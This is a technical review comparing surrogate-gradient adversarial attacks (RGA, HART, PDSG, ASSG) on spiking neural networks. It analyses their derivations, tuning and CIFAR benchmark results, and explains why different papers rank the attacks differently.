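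| ResNet-17 | CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 85.7 | 92.1 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

RGA did better with a single step, by up to 8.7 points. With PGD, both attacks succeeded almost every time. When the attacker computed the gradient on a second network with a different random seed, RGA's single-step lead grew to 13 points on the ResNet-17 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR10-DVS, with a budget of 0.02, both attacks reached about 59.5%.

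Doubling the number of steps raised RGA's single-step success on the non-leaky VGG-11 from 93.7% to 94.7% with direct encoding, and from 58.0% to 60.5% on a network with Poisson input. Bu and colleagues state that doubling doesn't help the attack through time, but in their results that attack's success rose from 55.0% to 56.8% with Poisson input. An attacker might get the same benefit by averaging the gradient over several draws, as is usual with Poisson encoding.

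Bu and colleagues also claim that RGA is less sensitive to neuron parameters. In the first three rows of the table, its single-step success rate varies by less than one point as the leak changes, while the attack through time varies by 5.4 points. An evaluator using only the attack through time would have found the non-leaky network harder to fool. Bu and colleagues compared six leak factors from 0.5 to 1, and at every one RGA had a higher success rate than FGSM had on a conventional quantised network. They conclude that LIF neurons offer no advantage in robustness.

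The comparison is slightly unfair to the baseline. According to the supplement to *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were set to the values with the highest success rates in tests on CIFAR-10, whereas the triangular surrogate kept its training width. Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024) later tuned that width in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*. Single-step success on the non-leaky VGG-11 rose from 86.3% to 90.4%, closing more than half of the gap to RGA. With $\tau = 0.5$ it rose only from 91.7% to 92.0%. The difference between the two leak settings shrank from 5.4 points to 1.6, so much of the sensitivity to leak seems to come from a badly chosen width.

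RGA's lower time and memory use is less open to dispute. In the supplement, an attack takes 6.3 seconds and 3.3 gigabytes with RGA, compared with 10.7 seconds and 4.1 gigabytes with backpropagation through time.

### The same average input, different rates

Hao and colleagues start from a weakness of all rate-based attacks, which is that a neuron's average input doesn't determine its rate. They describe a non-leaky neuron with a threshold of 1 that subtracts the threshold after each spike. Two neurons feed it with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and each is active in three of six time steps. The average input is always 0.5, but the order matters:

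| Order of inputs | Spikes in six steps | RGA slope | HART, $w=0.5$ | HART, $w=1$ | HART, $w=2$ | HART, $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Positive first | 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Negative first | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

RGA assigns the same slope in all three cases. The last four columns show the corresponding factor in Hao and colleagues' own attack, HART (hybrid adversarial attack based on rate and temporal information), for four surrogate widths $w$.

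HART starts from the gradient through time. It keeps a triangular surrogate at every time step but removes both links from one step to the next, the temporal path and the reset path. It then averages over time. In the notation used earlier, where $e$ is the effect of a neuron's spike on the loss and $d$ that of its potential, this gives

$$d = e \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g(v[t]),$$

where $g$ is the triangular surrogate with sharpness $1/w$. Because of the averaging, $e$ is the same at every step. The attacker can add up the surrogate values during the forward pass and then run backwards through the layers once, as in a conventional network.

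The width $w$ determines how much the attack relies on firing rates and how much on spike timing. A wide surrogate gives similar factors to neurons with the same average input, as the last column shows, so the attack approaches a pure rate attack. A narrow surrogate gives larger factors to neurons that came close to their thresholds at some point, and whether a neuron did so depends on when its inputs arrived. In tests on CIFAR-10, attack success rose to a single peak and then fell as the width increased, and the best width was smaller for leakier neurons. Hao and colleagues recommend trying a few evenly spaced widths.

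They expect timing to matter more for leaky neurons and short runs. Assuming that membrane potentials are spread uniformly, they derive that the variation in rate among neurons with the same input is proportional to $((T-1)(1-\tau)^2+1)/T^2$. With eight time steps ($T = 8$), this factor is 2.75 times as large for $\tau = 0.5$ as for a non-leaky neuron ($\tau = 1$). The rest of their closed-form formula is unreliable because one of its terms comes from integrating $1/x^2$ across $x = 0$, where it is infinite.

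### HART's gain, and what rate-only attacks miss

Hao and colleagues compared five attacks with the same budget and PGD settings as Bu and colleagues, except that PGD took ten steps on adversarially trained networks. The table shows some of the success rates in percent.

| Network and dataset | $\tau$ | Attack | CBA | BPTR | Through time | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | FGSM | 60.4 | 82.7 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
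| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1 | FGSM | 71.8 | 88.8 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-17, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | FGSM | 44.3 | 85.1 | 84.2 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.9 | PGD | 20.8 | 61.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 83.5 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | 0.9 | PGD | 27.6 | 72.0 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 |
| VGG, CIFAR10-DVS | 0.5 | PGD | 39.0 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 62.1 | 74.1 |
| VGG, CIFAR10-DVS | 1 | PGD | 54.7 | 87.1 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 93.0 |

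RGA's advantage over the attack through time disappears in the last four rows. On event data, RGA is 9 points behind with the leaky network and 3.5 points behind with the non-leaky one, which fits the expectation that averaging discards more when the neurons leak. With Poisson input and $\tau = 0.5$, RGA also trails by 7 points in a single-step attack over 16 time steps.

HART comes first in every row. For event data, Hao and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of the HART gradient and the gradient through time, and apparently report the better result. HART doesn't win in every experiment, however. With a budget of 2/255, PGD on the non-leaky VGG-11 succeeds in 65.3% of cases with HART and 65.6% with the gradient through time. On the network with $\tau = 0.5$, HART leads by 12 percentage points at the same budget.

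Even when the attack through time uses its best width, HART's single-step success is 4.3 points higher for $\tau = 0.5$ and 5.8 points higher without a leak. Tuning the width therefore doesn't explain the whole gain, and removing the links between time steps seems to help, possibly because it removes the reset path, which can reverse the sign of a gradient when the surrogate is too tall. An attack that omits only the reset path would test this.

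### Which neurons the derivations cover

The simplifications behind these attacks apply to different types of neuron. BPTR's constant slope is based on neurons without a leak. RGA's formula for leaky neurons assumes a reset to zero, because it restarts the count from rest after each spike. RGA's linear formula for non-leaky neurons is exact only if the neuron keeps any potential above the threshold after a spike. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.6, a non-leaky neuron that keeps this excess fires in 60% of steps, while one that resets to zero fires in every second step.

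Hao and colleagues prove that HART equals a rate gradient on average, but only if the neurons reset by subtracting the threshold and the surrogate values add up to a particular total. The CIFAR networks they attack apparently reset to zero instead, since their clean accuracies match those of Bu and colleagues' networks with that reset. The proof therefore doesn't explain HART's experimental success on these networks.

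The parallel spiking neuron is further removed from these assumptions. Its potential at each step is a learned weighted sum of the inputs from all steps, and it never resets, so its firing rate does not depend on how long the potential takes to climb from rest to threshold, as RGA assumes. Its rate can even fall as the input rises. If the learned weights for a step add up to −1 and the threshold there is −0.5, the neuron fires at a constant input of 0.4 but not at 0.6. RGA's slope is never negative, so it would have the wrong sign here. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude BPTR and RGA from their tests on this neuron. HART can still be used because it needs only potentials and thresholds, but on CIFAR-10 it succeeded in 44.7% of cases, compared with 78.5% for the training surrogate. This is probably because the same input can have opposite effects at different steps, and HART's average over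 time hides them.

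## Surrogates that adapt to the membrane potential

A fixed surrogate has the same width for every neuron, although some neurons have membrane potentials close to their thresholds and others don't. An attacker who can run the network can measure these potentials and set the width to match. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues propose the potential-dependent surrogate gradient (PDSG), which has one width for each channel, or group of neurons that apply the same filter at different positions in the image. The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) of Wang and colleagues has a separate sharpness for every neuron, time step and image.

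### PDSG: a width from the spread of the potentials

Mukhoty and colleagues showed that nudging a potential $u$ by random amounts $\delta z$ produces, on average, a Gaussian surrogate of width $\delta$. Their formula leaves $\delta$ open, and Lun and colleagues choose it by measurement. They treat the nudged potential $u' = u + \delta z$ as the potential after the attack, and assume that it follows the same normal distribution as the potentials before the attack, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Since $z = (u'-u)/\delta$, this gives

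$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\frac{\mu-u}{\delta},\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\right).$$

The finite-difference method needs a $z$ with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Setting $\delta = \sigma$ makes the variance 1, and the mean is 0 if $u = \mu$. The surrogate is then

$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V_{th})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The surrogate is therefore wider and flatter in channels whose potentials are more scattered. The attacker can compute $\sigma$ from the forward pass alone, so the method fits the stolen-device scenario, in which the training surrogate is unknown. Lun and colleagues accumulate $\sigma$ over the time steps. Wang and colleagues object that $\sigma$ is computed over the whole batch, so the gradient for one image can depend on the other images in the batch.

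### Two weak assumptions

Lun and colleagues acknowledge that the condition $u = \mu$ fails near the threshold, where the surrogate matters most. Potentials there are far from the mean because most neurons rarely fire. If the threshold lies two standard deviations above the mean, a neuron at the threshold has a $z$ with a mean of −2 and a mean square of 5 instead of 0 and 1, so the derivation doesn't hold for that neuron, even approximately.

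The other assumption, that the attack leaves the distribution of potentials unchanged, rests on an argument about stealth. A large change in firing rates would show up in the device's power consumption and could give the attack away. But even if the distribution stays the same, the nudges needn't have size $\sigma$. Suppose the attack moves each potential to

$$u' = \mu + \rho\,(u-\mu) + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\sigma\,\xi,$$

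where $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. The distribution is the same before and after for any $\rho$. For a neuron at the mean, the nudge has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma$, which is $0.44\,\sigma$ for $\rho = 0.9$ and reaches $\sigma$ only for $\rho = 0$, when the new potential has nothing to do with the old one. A small perturbation budget would suggest a $\rho$ close to 1, and so a narrower surrogate.

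PDSG is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb for scaling the surrogate to the membrane potentials it has to cover. The experiments have to show whether $\sigma$ is a good scale.

### Shifting the peak to the right

When Lun and colleagues plotted the surrogate gradients in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, most of the large values belonged to potentials just below the threshold, simply because more potentials lie there. They argue that such an attack concentrates on making silent neurons fire and neglects the possibility of silencing neurons that have fired. It may also drive up the firing rate until the gradients saturate. To restore the balance, they move the peak of the Gaussian to the right by $b = 0.5\,\sigma$:

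$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-V_{th}-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

We can treat the three-pixel neuron from the first section as its own channel. Its four potentials have a mean of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.195, so the shift is about 0.097.

| Time step | Distance from threshold | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.79 | 1.23 |
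| 3 (spike) | 0.05 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The value at the spike hardly changes, but the values at the silent steps fall, so the spike's share of the total rises from 46% to 59%.

How far the peak should move depends on how often the neurons fire. If the potentials are normally distributed, as Lun and colleagues assume, the surrogate values summed over all neurons form another Gaussian, centred halfway between $\mu$ and $V_{th}+b$. The totals on the two sides of the threshold are equal when this centre is at the threshold, which requires $b = V_{th}-\mu$. A shift of $0.5\,\sigma$ meets this condition only for a channel in which 31% of the potentials exceed the threshold.

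| Threshold above the mean by | Potentials above threshold | Their share of the surrogate total, no shift | With $b = 0.5\,\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,\sigma$ | 31% | 36% | 50% |
| $1\,\sigma$ | 16% | 24% | 36% |
| $2\,\sigma$ | 2.3% | 8% | 14% |

For channels that fire rarely, the shift corrects only part of the imbalance. Lun and colleagues instead chose the shift by experiment. In their ablation, which uses single-step FGSM with a budget of 8/255, attack success rises markedly as $b$ grows from zero, then falls when $b$ becomes too large. The ablation shows that the shift helps, but not that it helps by correcting the imbalance. Moving the peak also lowers the surrogate for the silent neurons, which are the majority, and this alone can affect the attack on a residual network like this one.

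### PDSG against fixed surrogates

The next table shows PDSG's margin over the best of the five fixed attack surrogates in Lun and colleagues' FGSM experiment, which used six training surrogates.

| Training surrogate | Best fixed attack surrogate | PDSG | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, $w=0.5$ | 65.4% | 79.9% | 14.5 |
| Rectangle, $w=1$ | 68.6% | 79.6% | 11.0 |
| Rectangle, $w=2$ | 73.0% | 84.7% | 11.7 |
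| Triangular | 68.1% | 79.8% | 11.7 |
| Arctangent | 66.9% | 82.1% | 15.2 |
| PDSG | 66.0% | 82.0% | 16.0 |

These gains are large and don't depend on knowing the training surrogate. But the comparison doesn't show that they come from adaptation, because PDSG differs from the fixed functions in three ways: it is Gaussian, its peak is off-centre, and its width changes with the potentials. A fixed-width Gaussian with the same shift would be the obvious control. The fixed surrogates also kept their customary widths, and the steady improvement from the narrowest rectangle to the widest suggests that some of them would have done better with tuned widths.

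Networks with different leak factors provide better evidence for adaptation, since the leak affects how far the potentials spread. Lun and colleagues trained four spiking ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with PDSG and with the surrogate used to train it. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Leak factor $\tau$ | FGSM, 8/255: training surrogate | FGSM, 8/255: PDSG | PGD, 2/255: training surrogate | PGD, 2/255: PDSG |
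|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63.8 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 70.4 |
| 0.5 | 52.4 | 79.6 | 66.7 | 69.6 |
| 0.75 | 45.2 | 79.6 | 60.6 | 68.0 |
| 1 (no leak) | 40.6 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 68.2 |

As the leak disappears, the training surrogate loses 23 points with FGSM and 19 with PGD, while PDSG loses 5 and 2. An evaluator who used only the training surrogate would conclude that neurons without a leak are considerably more robust. PDSG removes most of that difference. The training surrogate does better than PDSG in one case, the leakiest network under PGD.

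Measuring $\sigma$ slows the attacks. With one image at a time, FGSM takes 0.55 seconds with PDSG, compared with 0.33 with the training surrogate, and PGD takes 3.22 seconds, compared with 2.15.

### ASSG: a running average for every neuron

PDSG adapts to the spread of the potentials but not to their distance from the threshold. Two channels with a standard deviation of 0.2 get the same surrogate even if one has a mean of 0.9 and the other a mean of −1. A typical neuron in the second channel is ten standard deviations below the threshold and passes back almost no gradient. Neurons within a channel can also differ in their distance from the threshold.

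ASSG directly uses the distance between a neuron's membrane potential and its threshold. It builds on Wang and colleagues' bound, which keeps the average vanishing degree (the share of the surrogate's area that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does) below a cap $A$. ASSG takes this average over the steps of the attack, separately for each neuron, time step and image. This makes the bound tighter, because one neuron's distance from its threshold varies less during an attack than distances vary across neurons.

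Let $|v_k|$ be the neuron's distance from its threshold at attack step $k$. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues works as follows.

1. Before the attack, set a running average $M_0 = 1$ and a running deviation $D_0 = 0$ for each neuron, time step and image.
2. Run the network forwards on the current image and record every $|v_k|$.
3. Update the average: $M_k = \beta M_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,|v_k|$.
4. Update the deviation: $D_k = \beta D_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bigl|\,|v_k| - M_k\bigr|$.
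5. Compute the sharpness $\alpha_k = \omega/(M_k + \gamma D_k)$.
6. Run the backward pass with these values of sharpness, change the image and return to step 2.

The usual settings are $\beta = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. The constant $\omega$ depends on the cap and on the shape of the surrogate. For the arctangent it is

$$\omega = \frac{2}{\pi}\tan\left(\frac{\pi A}{2}\right),$$

which is about 3.07 for $A = 0.87$. Once the averages have settled and the deviation is zero, a neuron with an average distance of 0.5 has a sharpness of 6.1 and a neuron with an average distance of 2 has a sharpness of 1.5. (These values follow Wang and colleagues' convention. In the one used in earlier sections, they are 3.07 and 0.77.)

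The formula printed for step 4 subtracts $M_k$ from the signed distance $v_k$ instead of from $|v_k|$, which is presumably a misprint. For a neuron that stays silent, the printed version would make $D$ about twice $M$, cut the sharpness to a quarter and give a typical vanishing degree of about 0.56. But when Wang and colleagues measured the vanishing degrees under ASSG with $A = 0.87$, the distribution peaked at 0.867.

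If a neuron's distance hardly changes during the attack, $M$ approaches that distance and the vanishing degree equals $A$ by construction, so that peak isn't independent evidence that the gradients are good. The measurement does confirm that the distance hardly changes for most neurons. Under any fixed sharpness, by contrast, the vanishing degrees vary widely.

### The averages need time to settle

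Every average starts at 1, and the influence of that starting value shrinks by only a tenth per step. The next table shows two neurons whose distances stay constant at 0.5 and 2.

| Attack step | $M$ for distance 0.5 | Sharpness | $M$ for distance 2 | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 5.0 | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 2.00 | 1.5 |

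At the first step, ASSG is close to an arctangent with the same sharpness everywhere. After ten steps, the length of many published attacks, the nearer neuron's surrogate has barely begun to sharpen. This fits Wang and colleagues' plots of the loss, in which the training surrogate is ahead of ASSG early in the attack and falls behind later. Starting each average at the neuron's distance on the original image would remove the delay.

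The delay is much longer for Poisson-encoded images. Wang and colleagues hold the sharpness constant while they average the gradient over several random encodings, and they raise $\beta$ to 0.99. After all 50 attack steps, the starting value still makes up $0.99^{50}$, or 61%, of each average. Most of the adaptation therefore never happens, which may be why Poisson encoding is the only setting where HART does slightly better than ASSG.

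As the attack proceeds, the sharpness values spread into a single-peaked distribution with a long tail of very sharp surrogates. After 75 attack steps, Wang and colleagues found only low correlations between different images in the values for the same group of neurons and time steps. If these differences matter for the attack, a sharpness map computed once per network would be a poor substitute for adapting to each image. Sharing one sharpness across images, or across time steps, would test how much each kind of adaptation contributes.

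### How adaptation changes the weight of each neuron

A surrogate of sharpness $\alpha$ can be written as $\alpha\,k(\alpha v)$, where $k$ is its shape. For a neuron whose distance stays at $M$, the sharpness is $\omega/M$ and the surrogate's value is

$$\frac{\omega}{M}\,k(\omega) = \frac{c}{M}, \qquad c = \omega\,k(\omega).$$

With ASSG, a neuron's factor in the backward pass is thus inversely proportional to its distance from the threshold. A neuron at a distance of 0.5 counts 4 times as much as one at 2, compared with up to 16 times as much in the tail of a fixed arctangent. ASSG still gives more weight to neurons near their thresholds, but a few of them can less easily dominate the gradient.

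Wang and colleagues give $\omega$ for five shapes. The values below are for $A = 0.87$ and use their constants for each shape. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

| Shape | $\omega$ | Value at $A = 0.87$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | $(2/\pi)\tan(\pi A/2)$ | 3.07 | 0.06 |
| Sigmoid | $\ln\left(2/(1-A)-1\right)$ | 2.67 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | $\Phi^{-1}\left((1+A)/2\right)$ | 1.51 | 0.19 |
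| Triangular | $1-\sqrt{1-A}$ | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Rectangular | $A$ | 0.87 | 0.44 |

For neurons with a constant distance, changing the shape or the cap only changes $c$, which is the same for all of them. In a plain stack of layers without the reset path, this common factor doesn't affect a signed step. The shape can then matter only for neurons whose distance changes during the attack. The rectangle affects these neurons most, because it reaches only 1.15 times the average distance, so a neuron that drifts 15% further away than usual passes back no gradient. The arctangent would reduce that neuron's gradient by about a quarter.

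In a residual network, $c$ does matter, so tuning the cap there is partly a way of tuning the surrogate's height.

The rule has the same weaknesses as the bound it comes from. For neurons A and B from the section on sharpness, at distances of 0.1 and 0.8 with effects of +1 and −3 on the loss, the gradient with settled averages is proportional to $1/0.1 - 3/0.8 = 6.25$, so the attacker correctly raises the input. If B, which the attack can't reach, had an effect of −9 instead, the sum would be −1.25 and the attacker would wrongly lower the input. For neurons C and D, at distances of 0.05 and 0.15 with effects of −1 and +3, the two terms cancel and the attacker gets no direction.

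### How much of the gain comes from adaptation

Wang and colleagues include an arctangent surrogate whose fixed sharpness they tuned for the attack, a control that the PDSG experiments lack. Their main test case is a 19-layer SEW ResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. They attack it with 100 iterations of SA-PGD, their own variant of PGD, at a budget of 8/255. Together with their ablation of the deviation term, the results divide the gain into steps.

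| Attack surrogate | Success rate | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| Best fixed arctangent | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| ASSG without the deviation term | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| ASSG with $\gamma = 1.5$ | 88.4% | 11.6% |

ASSG improves on the training surrogate by 13.3 points. Switching to a well-chosen fixed function accounts for 8.9 of these, about two thirds, without any per-neuron bookkeeping, and adaptation accounts for the other 4.4. The 8.9-point gain combines the effects of changing the surrogate's shape, width and height, because the training surrogate for these networks is triangular with a height of 2 and an area of 2, and the best fixed arctangent differs from it in all three respects.

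The remaining 4.4 points still reduce the number of images that survive the attack by more than a quarter, and they are the clearest evidence that using a single sharpness for all neurons weakens the attack.

The total gain over the training surrogate is smaller on CIFAR-100. The table shows success rates in percent for all four training schemes that Wang and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Training scheme | Training surrogate | ASSG, $\gamma = 0$ | ASSG, $\gamma = 1.5$ | ASSG, $\gamma = 3.5$ |
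|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial training | 75.1 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | RAT | 71.0 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | With sparsity regularisation | 60.4 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 66.2 | 77.0 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial training | 88.3 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | RAT | 83.3 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | With sparsity regularisation | 82.7 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 88.1 |
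| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 84.2 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.4 |

With $\gamma = 1.5$, ASSG gains between 13 and 17 points on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 6 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is smaller partly because of a ceiling effect. The standard CIFAR-100 network misclassifies 48.1% of the images before any attack, and attacking with the training surrogate leaves only 11.7% classified correctly. ASSG lowers that to 6.8%, a relative reduction of about 40%.

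The gain is larger for the parallel spiking neuron. On CIFAR-10 with Auto-PGD, attack success rises from 78.5% with the training surrogate to 97.3% with ASSG. ASSG applies to this neuron unchanged because it needs only the distance between potential and threshold, whether or not the neuron leaks or resets.

### The cap was tuned for success

Wang and colleagues choose the cap $A$ by trial rather than deriving it from the theory. They try values from 0.82 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and report the success rate of the best one. The training surrogate was not tuned this way, so the 13.3-point gain over it overstates the benefit of the method itself. The comparison with the best fixed arctangent is fairer because both surrogates benefited from tuning.

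An attacker can legitimately try nine caps and keep whichever works, though this requires running nine attacks instead of one. Wang and colleagues report that success depends little on the exact cap, as the formula $c/M$ would suggest for neurons that stay at a nearly constant distance, so a single run with a cap of 0.87 should work nearly as well.

### What the deviation term does

The deviation term lowers the sharpness of neurons whose distance fluctuates. For example, a neuron whose distance stays at 0.5 has a sharpness of 6.1. If the distance instead swings between 0.1 and 0.9 with the same average, the deviation is 0.4 and the sharpness falls to $3.07/(0.5 + 1.5 \times 0.4) \approx 2.8$.

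Wang and colleagues introduced the term as a precaution, because if the running average underestimates the true average distance, the sharpness becomes too high and the vanishing degree exceeds the cap. In the table above, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1.5 increases attack success by 1.0 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100. Success continues to rise, more slowly, up to $\gamma = 3.5$ on most networks, so the setting in the main experiments is not the strongest one.

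The term must help by lowering the sharpness of some neurons more than others, since guarding against excessive sharpness doesn't fully explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues searched for the best cap again at each value of $\gamma$, this time between 0.6 and 0.95, and that search could already have lowered the sharpness of all neurons together.

One possible reason is that the fluctuation indicates which neurons the attack can move. A potential that shifts a lot as the image changes could plausibly cross the threshold from further away, and a wider surrogate accounts for this. $D$ would then roughly measure how far a potential can move, which $M$ alone does not. Wang and colleagues leave the question to future work. Replacing $M + \gamma D$ with the measured range of movement of each neuron's potential within the perturbation budget would test this explanation directly.

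### Time and memory

ASSG has to store two running values and a separate sharpness for every neuron, time step and image. Wang and colleagues timed 100 steps of SA-PGD on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images.

| Surrogate | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 11.3 s | 9.5 GB |
| PDSG | 13.7 s | 11.3 GB |
| ASSG | 15.4 s | 13.6 GB |

ASSG takes 36% more time and 43% more memory than the training surrogate, and PDSG takes 21% more time and 19% more memory. This overhead is modest for an evaluator who runs the attack once, but it matters more in adversarial training, which runs an attack on every batch. With only 5 to 10 steps per attack, the running averages would also still be close to their starting value.

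## Attack steps, optimisers and the conflicting rankings

The potential-dependent surrogate PDSG is much more successful than the training surrogate in one paper and less successful in another. Both results are for attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues report PGD success rates of 62.2% with PDSG and 28.2% with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps of Auto-PGD and report 69.3% with PDSG and 75.4% with the training surrogate.

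### Putting both papers on the same scale

The next table shows the two comparisons in percent. The ResNet-18 is Lun and colleagues' network, and the SEW ResNet-19 is Wang and colleagues'. SA-PGD is Wang and colleagues' optimiser for spiking networks. BPTR and RGA differentiate firing rates, and HART combines rates with some timing information.

| Attack surrogate | ResNet-18: FGSM | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: Auto-PGD | SEW ResNet-19: Auto-PGD | SEW ResNet-19: SA-PGD |
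|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 22.3 | 28.2 | 41.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| BPTR | – | – | – | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| RGA | 34.6 | 46.5 | 57.4 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| HART | 47.2 | 59.6 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| PDSG | 47.4 | 62.2 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 68.8 |
| ASSG | – | – | – | 84.1 | 88.4 |

These success rates probably have different denominators. Lun and colleagues must have left out images that their network already misclassified, because their weakest attack has a success rate of 4.1%, below the network's 9.35% error rate without an attack. Wang and colleagues seem to count all images, including the 21.3% that their network misclassifies before the attack. If those images stay misclassified, their Auto-PGD results can be converted to success rates over correctly classified images:

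| Attack surrogate | ResNet-18: Auto-PGD | SEW ResNet-19: Auto-PGD, converted |
|---|---|---|
| Training surrogate | 41.4 | 68.7 |
| RGA | 57.4 | 54.2 |
| HART | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| PDSG | 71.9 | 61.0 |

HART does equally well in both papers and RGA's results are close, though the match for HART may be a coincidence because the networks differ. On Wang and colleagues' SEW ResNet-19, PDSG does 11 points worse than on the ResNet-18, while the training surrogate does 27 points better. An explanation of the conflicting rankings therefore has to account for the training surrogate's poor result on the ResNet-18 at least as much as for PDSG's poor result on the SEW ResNet-19.

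### Does a longer attack reverse the order?

Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicting rankings to short attacks. They write that the earlier papers compared success rates only under 10-step PGD, and that the higher rates in those papers may just reflect a loss that grows faster in the first few steps.

That is only partly true of the earlier work. Lun and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD, and PDSG still led the training surrogate by 30 points, although the order could have reversed later if those runs were short as well. On Hao and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-11 for CIFAR-10, RGA was already 4 points behind the training surrogate after only ten steps.

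The loss curves offer little evidence that PDSG gains from a short attack. To gain, it would have to raise the loss faster than the training surrogate at first and more slowly later. Wang and colleagues report that the training surrogate and HART start above ASSG, which later overtakes them. If PDSG had started above the training surrogate, it would have started above ASSG too, but they don't list it among the methods that did.

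Lun and colleagues' own results at the smaller budget of 2/255 are better evidence for their explanation. The transformer in the table is a spiking version of the attention-based architecture.

| Network | FGSM: training surrogate | FGSM: PDSG | PGD: training surrogate | PGD: PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 41.1 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
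| Transformer, ImageNet | 47.5 | 54.9 | 90.0 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 4.1 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 10.7 |

On the three undefended networks, PDSG leads after a single step and trails after several, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. But on the adversarially trained network, where the two papers conflict, PDSG has a larger lead with PGD than with FGSM (34 points versus 25 at 8/255). The number of steps may well contribute to the reversal, but there is no sign of that on the adversarially trained network.

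### Neurons, architectures and training

PDSG performs worse than the training surrogate in every comparison that Wang and colleagues report. The comparisons cover three datasets, four neuron models, four architectures and four adversarial training schemes, which rules out explanations that apply to only one of these settings.

Their default neuron scales its input by one minus the leak factor, so its potentials cover a narrower range than those of Lun and colleagues' neuron, and a surrogate of a given width covers more of that range. They also trained a network with LIF-2, which doesn't scale its input this way and follows the same equation as Lun and colleagues' neuron. Under Auto-PGD, the training surrogate still outperforms PDSG, by 71.9% to 65.8%, so the neuron equation alone doesn't explain the reversal. Skip connections don't explain it either, since the training surrogate also outperforms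 PDSG on a plain VGG-9, which has none, by 72.4% to 67.6%.

The two groups also trained with different surrogates. Lun and colleagues' standard network used a rectangle with a half-width of 1, and the adversarially trained one presumably did too. Wang and colleagues used a triangle with the same half-width and a height of 2. The baseline is much stronger in Wang and colleagues' tests, although one would expect the switch to a triangle to weaken it. In Lun and colleagues' FGSM experiment, a triangle of height 1 did worse than that rectangle on all six networks. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the doubled height could matter in a residual network.

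The groups differ more in their adversarial training. Lun and colleagues trained against perturbations of 2/255, and Wang and colleagues against 8/255. On Lun and colleagues' ResNet-18, adversarial training cut the success rate of 8/255 PGD from 99.8% to 28.2% when the attack used the training surrogate, but only from 100% to 62.2% when it used PDSG. The network seems to have become resistant to attacks that use the training surrogate in particular.

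Two black-box attacks support this reading. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores, succeeds on 56.5% of the images at the same budget. RayS, which uses only the predicted class, succeeds on 33.3%. Both beat white-box PGD with the training surrogate, although the PGD attacker knows far more. Auto-PGD with the training surrogate, at 41.4%, beats RayS but is well below Square Attack.

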